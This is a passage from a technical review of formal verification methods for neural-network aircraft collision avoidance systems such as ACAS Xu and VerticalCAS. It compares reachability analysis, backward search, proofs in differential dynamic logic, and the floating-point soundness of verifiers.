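A program can rotate or stretch the set by transforming $c$ and the $v_i$ without changing the limits. The result is exact, so there is no wrapping effect. When a hidden unit may be active or inactive, the program can pass the set through it by splitting the set in two and adding one inequality to each half.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten closed-loop test cases for this method. In each, both aircraft have fixed speeds and headings and fly at the same altitude, so the tests use only five of the 45 networks. The ownship may start up to 5,000 ft to either side of its nominal position and up to 200 ft ahead of or behind it. The intruder flies straight.

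| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Initial distance (ft) | Time to collision if neither turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 | 100 s |
| Intruder tail chase | 463 | 900 | 43,736 | 100 s |
| Right gaining | 100 | 200 | 43,736 | No collision |
| Left gaining | 205 | 600 | 43,736 | 100 s |
| Left closing | 362 | 300 | 43,736 | 437 s |
| Right abeam | 609 | 750 | 43,736 | 100 s |
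| Right isosceles | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 | 100 s |
| Right closing | 636 | 450 | 43,736 | 100 s |
| Ownship tail chase | 497 | 60 | 43,736 | 100 s |
| Head-on | 600 | 600 | 120,000 | 100 s |

The last column follows from the published speeds and positions. "Right gaining" is a weak test because, from the nominal start, the aircraft would pass about 4,500 ft apart even if neither turned. To be on a collision course, the ownship would have to fly at about 116 ft/s instead of 100.

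Two programs, NNV and nnenum, found all ten cases safe, with separations well above 500 ft. The ownship usually turns away from the side the intruder approaches from. In the head-on case it turns right.

The network can often give several advisories within one set, so the number of sets multiplies. If the program combined every set with every advisory, ten steps could produce 781,250 sets. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues record which advisory belongs to which set, which reduces this to 512 when each set allows two advisories. The number still doubles at every step, whereas a grid merges all encounters that enter the same cell.

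NNV took about 39 hours per case and nnenum 172 seconds. In an earlier version of the study, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues could use NNV only for starting regions of ±100 ft, and they skipped most of the flight before the first turn. nnenum is faster partly because it uses a linear approximation of the aircraft's motion within each small set. The description mentions no allowance for the error in that approximation, so the NNV results are the stricter proofs.

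The programs also produce different results for two encounters. In 1,000 simulations of the intruder tail chase, the ownship's sideways position differed between them by an average of 243 ft and a maximum of more than 1,100 ft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that different numerical solvers or slightly different models of motion may be the cause. Either could explain the gap, because a tiny change in position near an advisory boundary can change the advisory and therefore the rest of the flight. The encounter is safe in both programs' results, but the programs do not model quite the same system.

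This system also differs from the one Clavière and colleagues analysed, because its networks run every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the ten cases cover only small parts of the state space. No case combines an ownship below 200 ft/s with an intruder above 1,000 ft/s. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, takes a similar approach to ACAS Xu, alternating between nnenum for the network's decisions and a toolkit called Verse for the aircraft's motion.

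ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied CLIPPER's test problems, also has a benchmark based on VerticalCAS, which CLIPPER's tests did not include. Its networks have five layers of 20 units. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of the competition, which had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. immrax treats every controller as if it acted continuously, which is a poor match for advisories that change once a second.

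### Rounding the state and searching backwards

Bak and Tran set out to check the ACAS Xu prototype at every speed and starting position. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that turns immediately at exactly the advised rate, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Two changes made the problem manageable. The first is to round the state before the network runs. The program divides positions, speeds and headings into boxes, and for every state in a box it gives the network the input for the box's centre. A single evaluation therefore gives the network's output for the whole box, without a tool such as ReluVal. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as the number of boxes stays manageable.

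The second change is to start from the collisions and work backwards. The NMAC zone is small compared with the region in which encounters can begin, and most states never lead to it. The search runs as follows:

1. Divide all NMAC states into small partitions. Each has a range of positions, speeds and headings, the advisory that was in force during the last second, and a record of whether the aircraft were level with each other or τ was counting down.
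2. For one partition, compute every state that the aircraft could have been in one second earlier if the ownship followed that advisory.
3. Find the boxes that these earlier states touch. Run the network at the centre of each box, once for each of the five advisories that might have come before.
4. Keep the boxes where the network gives the required advisory, and discard the rest.
5. If a kept box lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, it is a possible start of an encounter, and the search has found a path from there to an NMAC.
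6. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in this partition.

Step 2 is exact, because the motion is linear in the state variables that Bak and Tran use. If $A_a$ is the matrix for the motion under advisory $a$, then

$$s(t-1) = e^{-A_a}\, s(t)$$

Applying this to a whole set of states gives exactly the states from one second before. The sets are star sets under another name. When only some of the boxes pass step 4, the program cuts the set along the box boundaries, so it doesn't round anything outwards or join unrelated encounters.

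A toy version has only one state variable, the gap between two aircraft. A gap below 100 ft is an NMAC. COC shrinks the gap by 100 ft each second and a turn widens it by 100 ft. The system rounds the gap to the centre of a 100 ft box, so 205 ft becomes 250 ft. The network advises a turn at 250 ft and COC at every other centre, including 150 ft, where COC is a mistake.

The search starts with gaps of 0 to 100 ft. COC leads there from gaps of 100 to 200 ft, and the network advises COC at 150 ft, so the search keeps that box. One second earlier, COC would lead into the 100 to 200 ft box from gaps of 200 to 300 ft, but the network advises a turn at 250 ft, so the search discards those gaps. A turn would lead into the same box from gaps of 0 to 100 ft, but the network advises COC at 50 ft, so no predecessors remain. If encounters begin at long range, the rounded system is safe despite the mistake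 at 150 ft.

### What a proof for the rounded system leaves open

Bak and Tran prove two theorems about the method. One is soundness, meaning that the rounded system is safe if the search clears every partition. To prove it, they suppose an unsafe path exists and trace it backward from its last state. That state lies in some partition, the state before it is among the computed predecessors, and the network gives the required advisory in that earlier state's box, since otherwise the path would not exist. The search therefore keeps the earlier state, and every state before it, until it reaches the start of the encounter and reports the path.

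The guarantee covers only the rounded system. In the toy version, suppose the unrounded network advises COC at 205 ft and again at 105 ft. The real gap then shrinks from 205 to 105 to 5 ft, which is an NMAC. Rounding prevented this by treating 205 ft as 250 ft. Bak and Tran suggest a design for certification in which the aircraft's software rounds the state in the same way, so that a safety proof would cover the aircraft.

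Whenever the search finds a path to an NMAC, the program takes a starting point from that path and runs the original network from there without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the original system is unsafe. If they don't, the program halves one of the box sizes and searches again. By the completeness theorem, this process ends either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a real collision in the original one.

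The argument is simplest when there is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories and all end in an NMAC. The combined motion is linear and reversible, so it carries the ball to a region of nonzero volume inside the NMAC zone. Once the partitions are small enough, one of them fits inside that region, and searching back from it leads to real NMACs. If no such ball exists, the theorem relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic, and the process could take impractically long.

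The process stops as soon as the rounded system passes, even if the original network still has a collision that smaller boxes would have exposed. A proof therefore doesn't establish that the original system is safe, although a real collision does show that it is unsafe.

The backward search is also not guaranteed to end. When the aircraft stay level with each other, a path could in theory go back forever without reaching a starting state. Bak and Tran never observed this.

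### Collisions in the original networks

For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran began with boxes of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. This divides the NMAC states into 1,267,200 partitions: 4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 advisories × 2 encounter types (level or countdown). The search usually took less than a minute to find a path to an NMAC that also occurred with the original, unrounded networks.

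In one encounter, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and an intruder approaches from ahead and to the left at 1,113 ft/s. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, and about 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 ft apart. Flying straight would have been little better, with a gap of about 490 ft. A steady weak left turn from the same moment would have left a gap of about 2,700 ft, so the ownship had enough time but turned the wrong way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, but these changes may not be necessary.

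The tail chase is more troubling because the network's advice brings the aircraft together. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, and the intruder approaches at 1,100 ft/s from far behind and slightly to the left. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and overtake it about 4,300 ft to its right. While the intruder is still more than 54,000 ft away, the network advises a weak right turn. The ownship keeps turning right into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

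Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran looked for speeds at which the system is safe. They proved that the rounded system is safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, for any intruder speed. The proof used boxes of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, covered 3.7 million partitions and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Some of these intruders are faster than the ownship. Faster intruders made a guarantee impossible earlier, but the intruders here cannot turn to pursue the ownship.

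Testing only once a second is a serious weakness at such high speeds. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the full width of the NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could collide between two tests. To cover the time between tests, the search would have to start from every state that passes through the zone during the following second, and the result might be different.

At ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was safe for level encounters but not when the aircraft were changing altitude. After refining the boxes, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s, the intruder at 1,198 ft/s and 75 seconds until loss of vertical separation. When that time ran out, the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart, 1.5 ft inside the limit.

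Such a narrow failure depends on details. The 45 networks correspond to nine values of τ. Bak and Tran's trace switches networks as if the sixth value were 50 seconds, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give it as 40. If 40 is correct, the simulated aircraft used the wrong network for about ten seconds of the countdown, and the NMAC might disappear with the right one. The level encounters are unaffected because they use only the networks for τ = 0.

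Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not make the system safe either. In a 159-second level encounter, an ownship at 111 ft/s collides with an intruder at 390 ft/s. The advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the end, just as the bearing value jumps. Cartesian inputs avoid this jump.

### How often simulation finds these collisions

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for level encounters and another 100 for encounters with a change of altitude. They drew speeds and angles evenly from the full ranges. Level encounters averaged about 17 unsafe paths per batch. Encounters with a change of altitude averaged 0.07, or about seven unsafe paths in 150 million simulations. Their average was lower because τ also has to reach 0 at the wrong moment.

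Most random encounters would be harmless even without an avoidance system. From 60,000 ft, only about 0.26% of directions lead into a circle with a radius of 500 ft, which is roughly 3,900 of the 1.5 million encounters. Seventeen failures would therefore mean that the networks prevent more than 99% of the near collisions. The system would look excellent in a comparison of totals with and without it, even if some of the 17 were tail chases that it had turned into collisions.

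Bak and Tran's text describes the unsafe level cases as mostly a slow intruder and a fast ownship. Their own averages show the opposite, with the ownship at 133 ft/s and the intruder at 998 ft/s. The backward search found collisions well outside the range of speeds at which simulation did:

| | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, level encounter | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
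| Slowest intruder, level encounter | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A developer with only the simulations might have concluded that an ownship above 500 ft/s was safe. These counts do not estimate the risk in real traffic, where speeds and headings are not evenly distributed. An earlier simulation, based on how aircraft actually manoeuvre and with noisy sensors, put the probability of an NMAC with these networks at about 1 in 10,000, but it could not separate the effect of the noise from that of the networks. Bak and Tran's collisions occur with perfect sensors, so the networks' advice must have caused them.

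### Why the HorizontalCAS proof still holds

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HorizontalCAS avoids every NMAC under their assumptions, and Bak and Tran found NMACs in a closely related system under equally favourable assumptions. The results are compatible because the networks, inputs and speeds differ.

Speed appears to matter most. Bak and Tran repeated their search at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s and proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe, clearing all 38,400 partitions in 60.6 seconds. On 128 virtual processors, the search used at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for HorizontalCAS. The early prototype passes under the same narrow conditions as HorizontalCAS but fails badly elsewhere, which is a good reason not to assume the HorizontalCAS result holds at other speeds.

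The faster proof also establishes less than the HorizontalCAS proof, which applies to the networks as trained and guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft. The faster proof applies to the rounded networks, requires exact turn rates, and guarantees a separation of only 500 ft at each test, so the aircraft could come within about 460 ft of each other between tests.

### Forward or backward

Backward search is the better way to find failures. It starts from the only states that matter for safety and follows exact paths, and anyone can check a collision it finds by running the original networks. It also handles a full range of speeds, because most partitions run out of predecessors early in the search. Even in the large proof for fast ownships, no partition took more than 63 seconds.

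Forward analysis is better suited to uncertain conditions than backward search. A grid-based analysis can account for a pilot who turns at slightly the wrong rate, responds late or follows a faulty sensor, and the resulting proof covers the network itself. In a backward search, each of these possibilities would multiply the states the aircraft might have come from. Star sets are more precise than a grid, but so far researchers have used them to prove safety only for selected encounters.

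For a new system, it makes sense to search backwards first. If the search finds a collision even with perfect sensors and pilots who follow the advisories, the system is not ready for a harder test. If it finds none, the forward proof is worth running, though it takes much longer to compute.

A backward search could also cover the unrounded network. For each box, the program would use a verifier to check whether the network can give the required advisory anywhere in the box, instead of running the network only at the centre. It would keep every box where the network can, so it would never discard a real path, and clearing every partition would prove the original system safe at the moments tested. The search would be slower and might find spurious paths, but it would need verifier queries only for the boxes it visits. Bak and Tran did not try this.

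## Checking the network against a region already proved safe

A reachability proof derives its invariant set from the network's behaviour, so developers have to recompute the set whenever they retrain the network. Another way to establish safety for all time is to first prove, without using the network, which advisories keep a safe manoeuvre available in each state. A verifier then checks that the network gives only those advisories.

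The check covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't have to follow encounters from second to second. But it fails if the network gives a bad advisory anywhere in the proved region, even in a cell that no encounter enters. A reachability proof can still succeed with a bad advisory in such a cell.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved such regions for the vertical advisories of ACAS X. They used *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A program in dL can set a variable, choose freely between options, discard runs that fail a test, let quantities change according to differential equations, and repeat all of this any number of times. A typical safety statement has the form

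$$\phi \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \psi$$

It means that if $\phi$ is true at the start, $\psi$ is true after every possible run of the loop, however many times the controller acts and the aircraft move. For ACAS X, $\phi$ is the condition that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory, and $\psi$ is the condition that there is no NMAC. The controller may keep its advisory or switch to any other advisory whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot may accelerate in any way that complies with the advisory.

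The proof treats speeds, accelerations and the size of the NMAC zone as symbols, so it holds for any values. It also covers every instant of flight, including those between the reachability analysis's tests, which happen once a second. People have to devise the regions, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

To find the safe region for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues follow the pilot who complies as weakly as possible. If the ownship is climbing at rate $v$, the target rate is $u$ and the minimum acceleration is $a$, then after $t$ seconds the ownship has climbed at least

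$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{before it reaches the target rate} \\[2pt] ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The intruder is safe if it is more than 100 ft below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. The model puts no upper limit on how fast the pilot climbs, so an intruder above the path never counts as safe for a climb advisory.

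Suppose, for example, that an ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min), with a level intruder 40 ft above it and six seconds until horizontal separation is lost. If the climb continues, the ownship rises 150 ft in that time and ends up 110 ft above the intruder, so the climb is safe. If the system instead advises a strengthened descent to 1,500 ft/min, the pilot accelerates downwards at a third of gravity. The ownship first has to lose its upward speed, and after six seconds it is only about 73 ft below the intruder. This is an NMAC, so the descent is unsafe by this test.

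Jeannin and colleagues also proved regions for a pilot who responds late and may accelerate the wrong way before responding. That version permits COC if some advisory would still be safe after waiting until the system can next issue one and then for the pilot to respond. They compared the proved regions with the ACAS X table of the time, which has over 29 million interpolation regions, and found cases where the table's advisory conflicted with the safety theorem.

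### Advisories that a later one can correct

The designers of ACAS X objected that this test was too strict. Early in an encounter, the system often gives COC or a mild advisory such as "do not climb". Following that advisory indefinitely would not prevent an NMAC, but it doesn't have to, because the system can issue a stronger one if the aircraft keep converging. The designers therefore regarded many of the reported counterexamples as false alarms.

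Jeannin and colleagues defined a *safeable* advisory as one that is safe or that later advisories can still make safe. They take the lowest and highest paths that the ownship could follow under the advisory until the system can issue the next one. The advisory is safeable if the ownship can avoid the intruder with either the strongest strengthening from the end of one path or the strongest reversal from the end of the other. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that a system which gives only safeable advisories has no NMAC, provided that it starts in a safeable state.

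The descent in the example is safeable. One second into it, the ownship is still climbing at about 14 ft/s. If the system then advises a strengthened climb to 2,500 ft/min, the ownship passes about 150 ft above the intruder. The bad reversal leads to an NMAC only if the system fails to correct it in time.

### Straight boundaries for a network verifier

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, dealt with two obstacles to checking a network against these regions. The regions have curved boundaries, because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, while Reluplex accepts only linear constraints. They also depend on the distance and closing speed of the aircraft, but a VerticalCAS network receives only τ in their place.

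They replaced distance and closing speed with τ and assumed the worst closing speed, which is close to zero, so the ownship must stay vertically clear for the rest of the flight. To make the regions linear, they grouped climb rates into ranges of 2 ft/s and replaced each curve with short straight segments, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow. They then cut the region into slices, each bounded by two values of τ and two straight lines in altitude. In each slice, Reluplex searched for a point where the network gives an advisory that is not safeable even though another advisory is.

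The nine networks each had six hidden layers of 45 units. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 slices, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%). In 2,605 of those slices, about two thirds, the network advised COC. Some counterexamples were real problems, such as a COC advisory with an intruder at nearly the same altitude and seconds left.

Julian and colleagues varied the length of the straight-line segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds and also placed them so that the unsafe region shrank instead of growing. They found 1,476 counterexamples for advisories issued after COC at every setting, so the straight lines did not cause them.

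Many counterexamples arose because the test required more precision than any trained network can achieve. The states where a climb isn't safeable and those where a descent isn't safeable can meet at a single point, with no other advisory safeable nearby. A network passes only if it switches from climb to descent exactly at that point. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave room for an inexact switch. But that would skip the states where only one advisory is safeable, and a proof would then have to show that encounters stay out of them.

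### Checking only the critical states

In most states the choice of advisory doesn't matter yet. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used this to shrink the problem. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, divide the states of an encounter into four kinds:

- *safeable*, where the ownship can still avoid the intruder at the next step whatever it does now;
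- *critical*, where it can do so only if it chooses the right action now;
- *unsafe*, where no present action guarantees that it can avoid the intruder;
- *fail*, where a collision is happening or unavoidable.

An encounter can't pass from a safeable state to an unsafe one without going through a critical state. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, an encounter that starts in a safeable or critical state never ends in a collision. Genin's *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* therefore claims a guarantee for a large part of the state space, but not all of it.

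Genin and colleagues tested the idea on a simple two-dimensional game in which two aircraft approach each other at constant horizontal speed and choose their vertical accelerations. The intruder tries to intercept the ownship, whose maximum acceleration is a third greater. They used reinforcement learning to train a network with two hidden layers of 16 units to avoid the intruder while changing altitude as little as possible.

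Of 23.2 million small cubes of states, only 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of these and found a counterexample in more than 90% of the rest. However, only 9.9% of a random sample of encounters entered a critical cube, and the sample doesn't show how many of those ended in a collision. A network can therefore fail in most of the critical cubes, where its choice matters, and still do well in most simulations.

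### From permitted actions to the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, generalized this approach into a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a finished dL proof about a *control envelope*, a controller that may choose any action from a permitted set. Existing software converts the envelope into a formula $\zeta_c$ that is true exactly when an action is permitted in the current state. The proof also provides an invariant $\zeta_s$, a condition that stays true as long as the controller takes only permitted actions.

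Their soundness theorem concerns a network $g$ that replaces the envelope. If a verifier shows that no input satisfies

$$\zeta_s \wedge \neg \zeta_c$$

where the action is the network's output, then the safety statement proved for the envelope also holds for $g$. In words, the network never chooses a forbidden action in a state that satisfies the invariant. The argument is the same kind of induction as for reachable sets, with the dL proof guaranteeing that a permitted action keeps the system inside the invariant.

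Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows another. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $B$ the strongest braking. The invariant is that $p > 0$ and $2Bp \ge v^2$, which ensures that the car can still stop in time. The controller may always brake fully, and it may take a gentler action if the invariant will still hold when it next acts.

They trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 units. It chose forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They then trained it further, starting some runs inside the regions where it had failed. They proved the retrained network safe for trips of any length, except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof about the car did not change, so they had to repeat only the network check, which took about two minutes. For comparison, they tested four tools that follow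 the system through time, giving them 0.009% of the states. Only one proved anything, and its guarantee covered 0.1 seconds.

### Exact answers for curved constraints

The condition $2Bp \ge v^2$ is nonlinear, so an ordinary network verifier can't check it. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, that reduces queries with such conditions to linear ones and still gives exact answers.

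Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. With $B = 100$, for example, the invariant's boundary is $p = v^2/200$, which requires a gap of at least 2 at a closing speed of 20. The tangent to this curve at a speed of 30 requires a gap of only 1.5 at a speed of 20. A state with a gap of 1.8 at that speed therefore satisfies the linear condition but lies outside the invariant. If the network chooses a forbidden action there, the linear verifier reports a false counterexample.

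The 2019 study had no step for removing such points, but Mosaic removes them using the structure of a ReLU network. Each counterexample lies in a region where no hidden unit changes mode, so a single linear formula describes the network there. Mosaic substitutes that formula for the network and uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any point in the region violates the original, curved condition. The solver handles only the network's few inputs, not its hundreds of hidden units. If no point violates the condition, Mosaic discards the region and continues until it has examined every region.

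Mosaic is therefore *complete* as well as sound, meaning it returns "unsafe" exactly when a real violation exists within the chosen input ranges. Its worst-case running time is still exponential. To limit the work, Mosaic divides the inputs into non-overlapping pieces, so the verifier never explores the same piece twice. For one VerticalCAS network, the condition had up to 39 trillion logical combinations, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries.

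### The VerticalCAS results

Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units, the same design as in the 2019 study, for intruders in level flight. They took the envelope and invariant from Jeannin's original theorem, not the one about safeable advisories. A network passes only if, whenever the previous advisory would be safe if followed for ever, its next advisory would be too. The table lists the networks by previous advisory:

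| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
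| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

The exact step made a difference. With straight lines alone, the network for "do not climb" would have failed because of spurious counterexamples.

The published example of an unsafe decision resembles the encounter with the intruder 40 ft above. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network reverses to advising a strengthened descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

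The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, because a region can be tiny or one that aircraft rarely enter.

The two "safe" results are also narrow in scope. Teuber and colleagues leave out COC, so they don't test the network that follows COC or examine what happens when another network returns to it. In the 2019 study, COC accounted for most of the counterexamples. Each result also covers only one network's decisions. If the ownship has been told not to climb and the network then advises a descent, the next advisory comes from the "descend" network, which is unsafe. Proving the whole system safe would require all the networks to pass. A partial search with intruders that climb or descend found NMACs even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

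### Whether this refutes the reachability proof

Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe for level intruders, and Teuber and colleagues found more than 100,000 regions of unsafe decisions in VerticalCAS for level intruders. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Reachability proof | VerSAILLE check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 25 units | 6 of 45 units |
| States covered | Those that encounters can reach from the chosen start | All in which the previous advisory would stay safe |
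| Relative altitude | Up to 3,000 ft | Up to 8,000 ft |
| Ownship's vertical rate | Up to 2,500 ft/min | Up to 6,000 ft/min |
| τ | 40 s to 0, then indefinitely | 40 s to 6 s |
| Acceleration after an ordinary climb advisory | 12.2 ft/s², widened to 7.2–17.2 | At least 8.05 ft/s², no upper limit |
| COC | Included | Left out |
| Correction by later advisories | Counts | Does not count |

The counterexamples come from different networks than the reachability proof, so they don't refute it. Teuber and colleagues don't claim that they do, and describe earlier work as having both proved and disproved the safety of VerticalCAS in special cases.

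Both results could even be true of the same network. In the encounter with the intruder 40 ft above and six seconds left, the reversal is an unsafe decision, so a network that made it would fail the VerSAILLE check. But the reachability proof guarantees 390 ft of separation at τ = 0 under its nominal limits. From this state, even the strongest climb would leave the aircraft only about 200 ft apart, and the strongest descent about 125 ft. The state therefore can't belong to the reachable set, and whatever the network advises there has no effect on the proof. (This argument doesn't work for the run with the widest limits, which guarantees only 101 ft.)

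The missing upper limit on the pilot's response could account for other counterexamples. For example, the ownship may have descended well below the intruder when the network relaxes the advisory to "do not descend". The pilot may then climb at any rate, so the VerSAILLE check counts the advisory as unsafe even if the intruder is 3,000 ft above. Julian and Kochenderfer assume that the pilot levels off and stays level, which is harmless. It is unclear how many of the regions are of this kind. A weak response is a less likely explanation, since the widest reachability run allows accelerations below the VerSAILLE minimum and still gives a proof.

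The network may correct some of the unsafe decisions a second later. The NMAC after six seconds is strong evidence against the 45-unit networks only if an encounter can reach that starting state and the network doesn't correct its advice in time.

The difference in states covered is enough to reconcile the two results and seems the most likely explanation. This is still a conjecture for the 45-unit networks, because neither study computes which unsafe states they can reach. Running the grid analysis on those networks, with the intruder's vertical rate fixed at zero, would provide evidence either way. If the reachable set contained no NMAC, the unsafe decisions would be harmless under that analysis's assumptions. If it contained one, a backward search from the counterexample regions could determine whether the path is real.

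The reverse experiment, a VerSAILLE check of the 25-unit networks, should be quick because they have fewer than half as many hidden units. If the networks passed, the result would independently support the reachability proof, at least for decisions other than COC. A failure would be only weak evidence against the proof, because the check rejects networks for decisions that no encounter requires. Replacing the invariant from Jeannin's original theorem with the safeable one would make the check fairer, but the problem of switching at a single point would probably return.

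## From a proof about a model to aircraft software

The proofs so far treat a network as a mathematical function evaluated with exact real numbers, but an aircraft would run compiled code on a flight computer. For a reachability proof to cover that aircraft, the code must give only advisories that the proof allowed in each cell, and pilots, intruders and sensors must stay within the assumed limits. Besides using the right weights, the code must convert units correctly, pick the right network for the previous advisory and τ, and attach the right turn to each advisory. A proof about the right networks would not cover flight software that used the wrong network for part of a countdown, as Bak and Tran's simulations may have done.

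Even code without such mistakes does not compute quite the function that the verifier analysed, because computers round.

### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the sum of 2<sup>53</sup>, 1 and −2<sup>53</sup> as an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot store 2<sup>53</sup> + 1. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1, the exact answer.

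Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact output, and *practically sound* if they contain whatever the deployed program computes. The sum shows how a verifier can be the first without being the second. Careful interval arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, its interval is [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum. A flight computer that adds from left to right gets 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had added in the same order, its interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both answers.

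Szász and colleagues used this gap to build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can be safe as a mathematical function but unsafe on a particular machine. Every verifier they tested missed the change. A verifier can also be wrong about an ordinary network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a pretrained network and searched for inputs that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

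Both studies concern the robustness of classifiers, not collision avoidance. But small networks are vulnerable too, since Szász and colleagues prove their result for plain sums, and every hidden unit in VerticalCAS computes one. However, training on a score table is very unlikely to produce a hidden switch, and rounding errors are tiny compared with most gaps between scores. The risk is at the boundaries between advisories, where two scores nearly tie. There, a verifier can correctly rule out an advisory for the exact network, but the code can still give that advisory because of rounding.

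### A margin for rounding

Jia and Rinard conclude that verification has to model floating-point effects either accurately or conservatively. For a reachability proof, the conservative option needs only a small change to the queries. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between an exact score and the score that the code computes. If the code prefers advisory $a$ to advisory $b$, the exact score of $a$ can be at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of $b$. The analysis can therefore use a slightly larger advisory set:

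$$A_c^{\varepsilon} = \{\, a : \text{at some } s \in c,\ \tilde{Q}_p(s,a) \ge \tilde{Q}_p(s,b) - 2\varepsilon \text{ for all } b \,\}$$

This set contains every advisory the code can give in the cell. A few cells near a boundary gain an advisory, and the rest of the computation stays the same.

Textbook error analysis gives a value for $\varepsilon$. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 2<sup>−24</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. A unit with 25 inputs adds 25 products and an offset, so no term is rounded more than 26 times. The unit's error is then at most about 1.6 millionths of the sum of its terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Later layers can magnify the error, so $\varepsilon$ depends on the weights. A network with a hidden switch would have a large $\varepsilon$, because the bound has to cover the effect of the switch. The proof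 would then have to allow for extra advisories and would probably fail, which is better than a false guarantee.

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness, and a bound this simple may well be too loose for a large network. It is more likely to be tight enough for a network with 125 hidden units. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. Fixed-point numbers are in effect integers, so addition is exact unless the result is too large to store, and the order of the additions doesn't change the sum.

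Another approach is to verify the program itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on neural-network code and notes that they scale poorly to large networks. The VerticalCAS networks are small, but they require many queries. At one second per query, the 52.5 million queries for VerticalCAS would take about 20 months of processor time, and the 14.8 billion for HorizontalCAS would take about 470 years. Software verifiers would make more sense for the few queries where the scores nearly tie.

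### Rounding the inputs

If the flight software rounds every state as Bak and Tran suggest, the network can receive only a finite set of inputs. It then behaves like a lookup table, and developers can check it by running it on every input.

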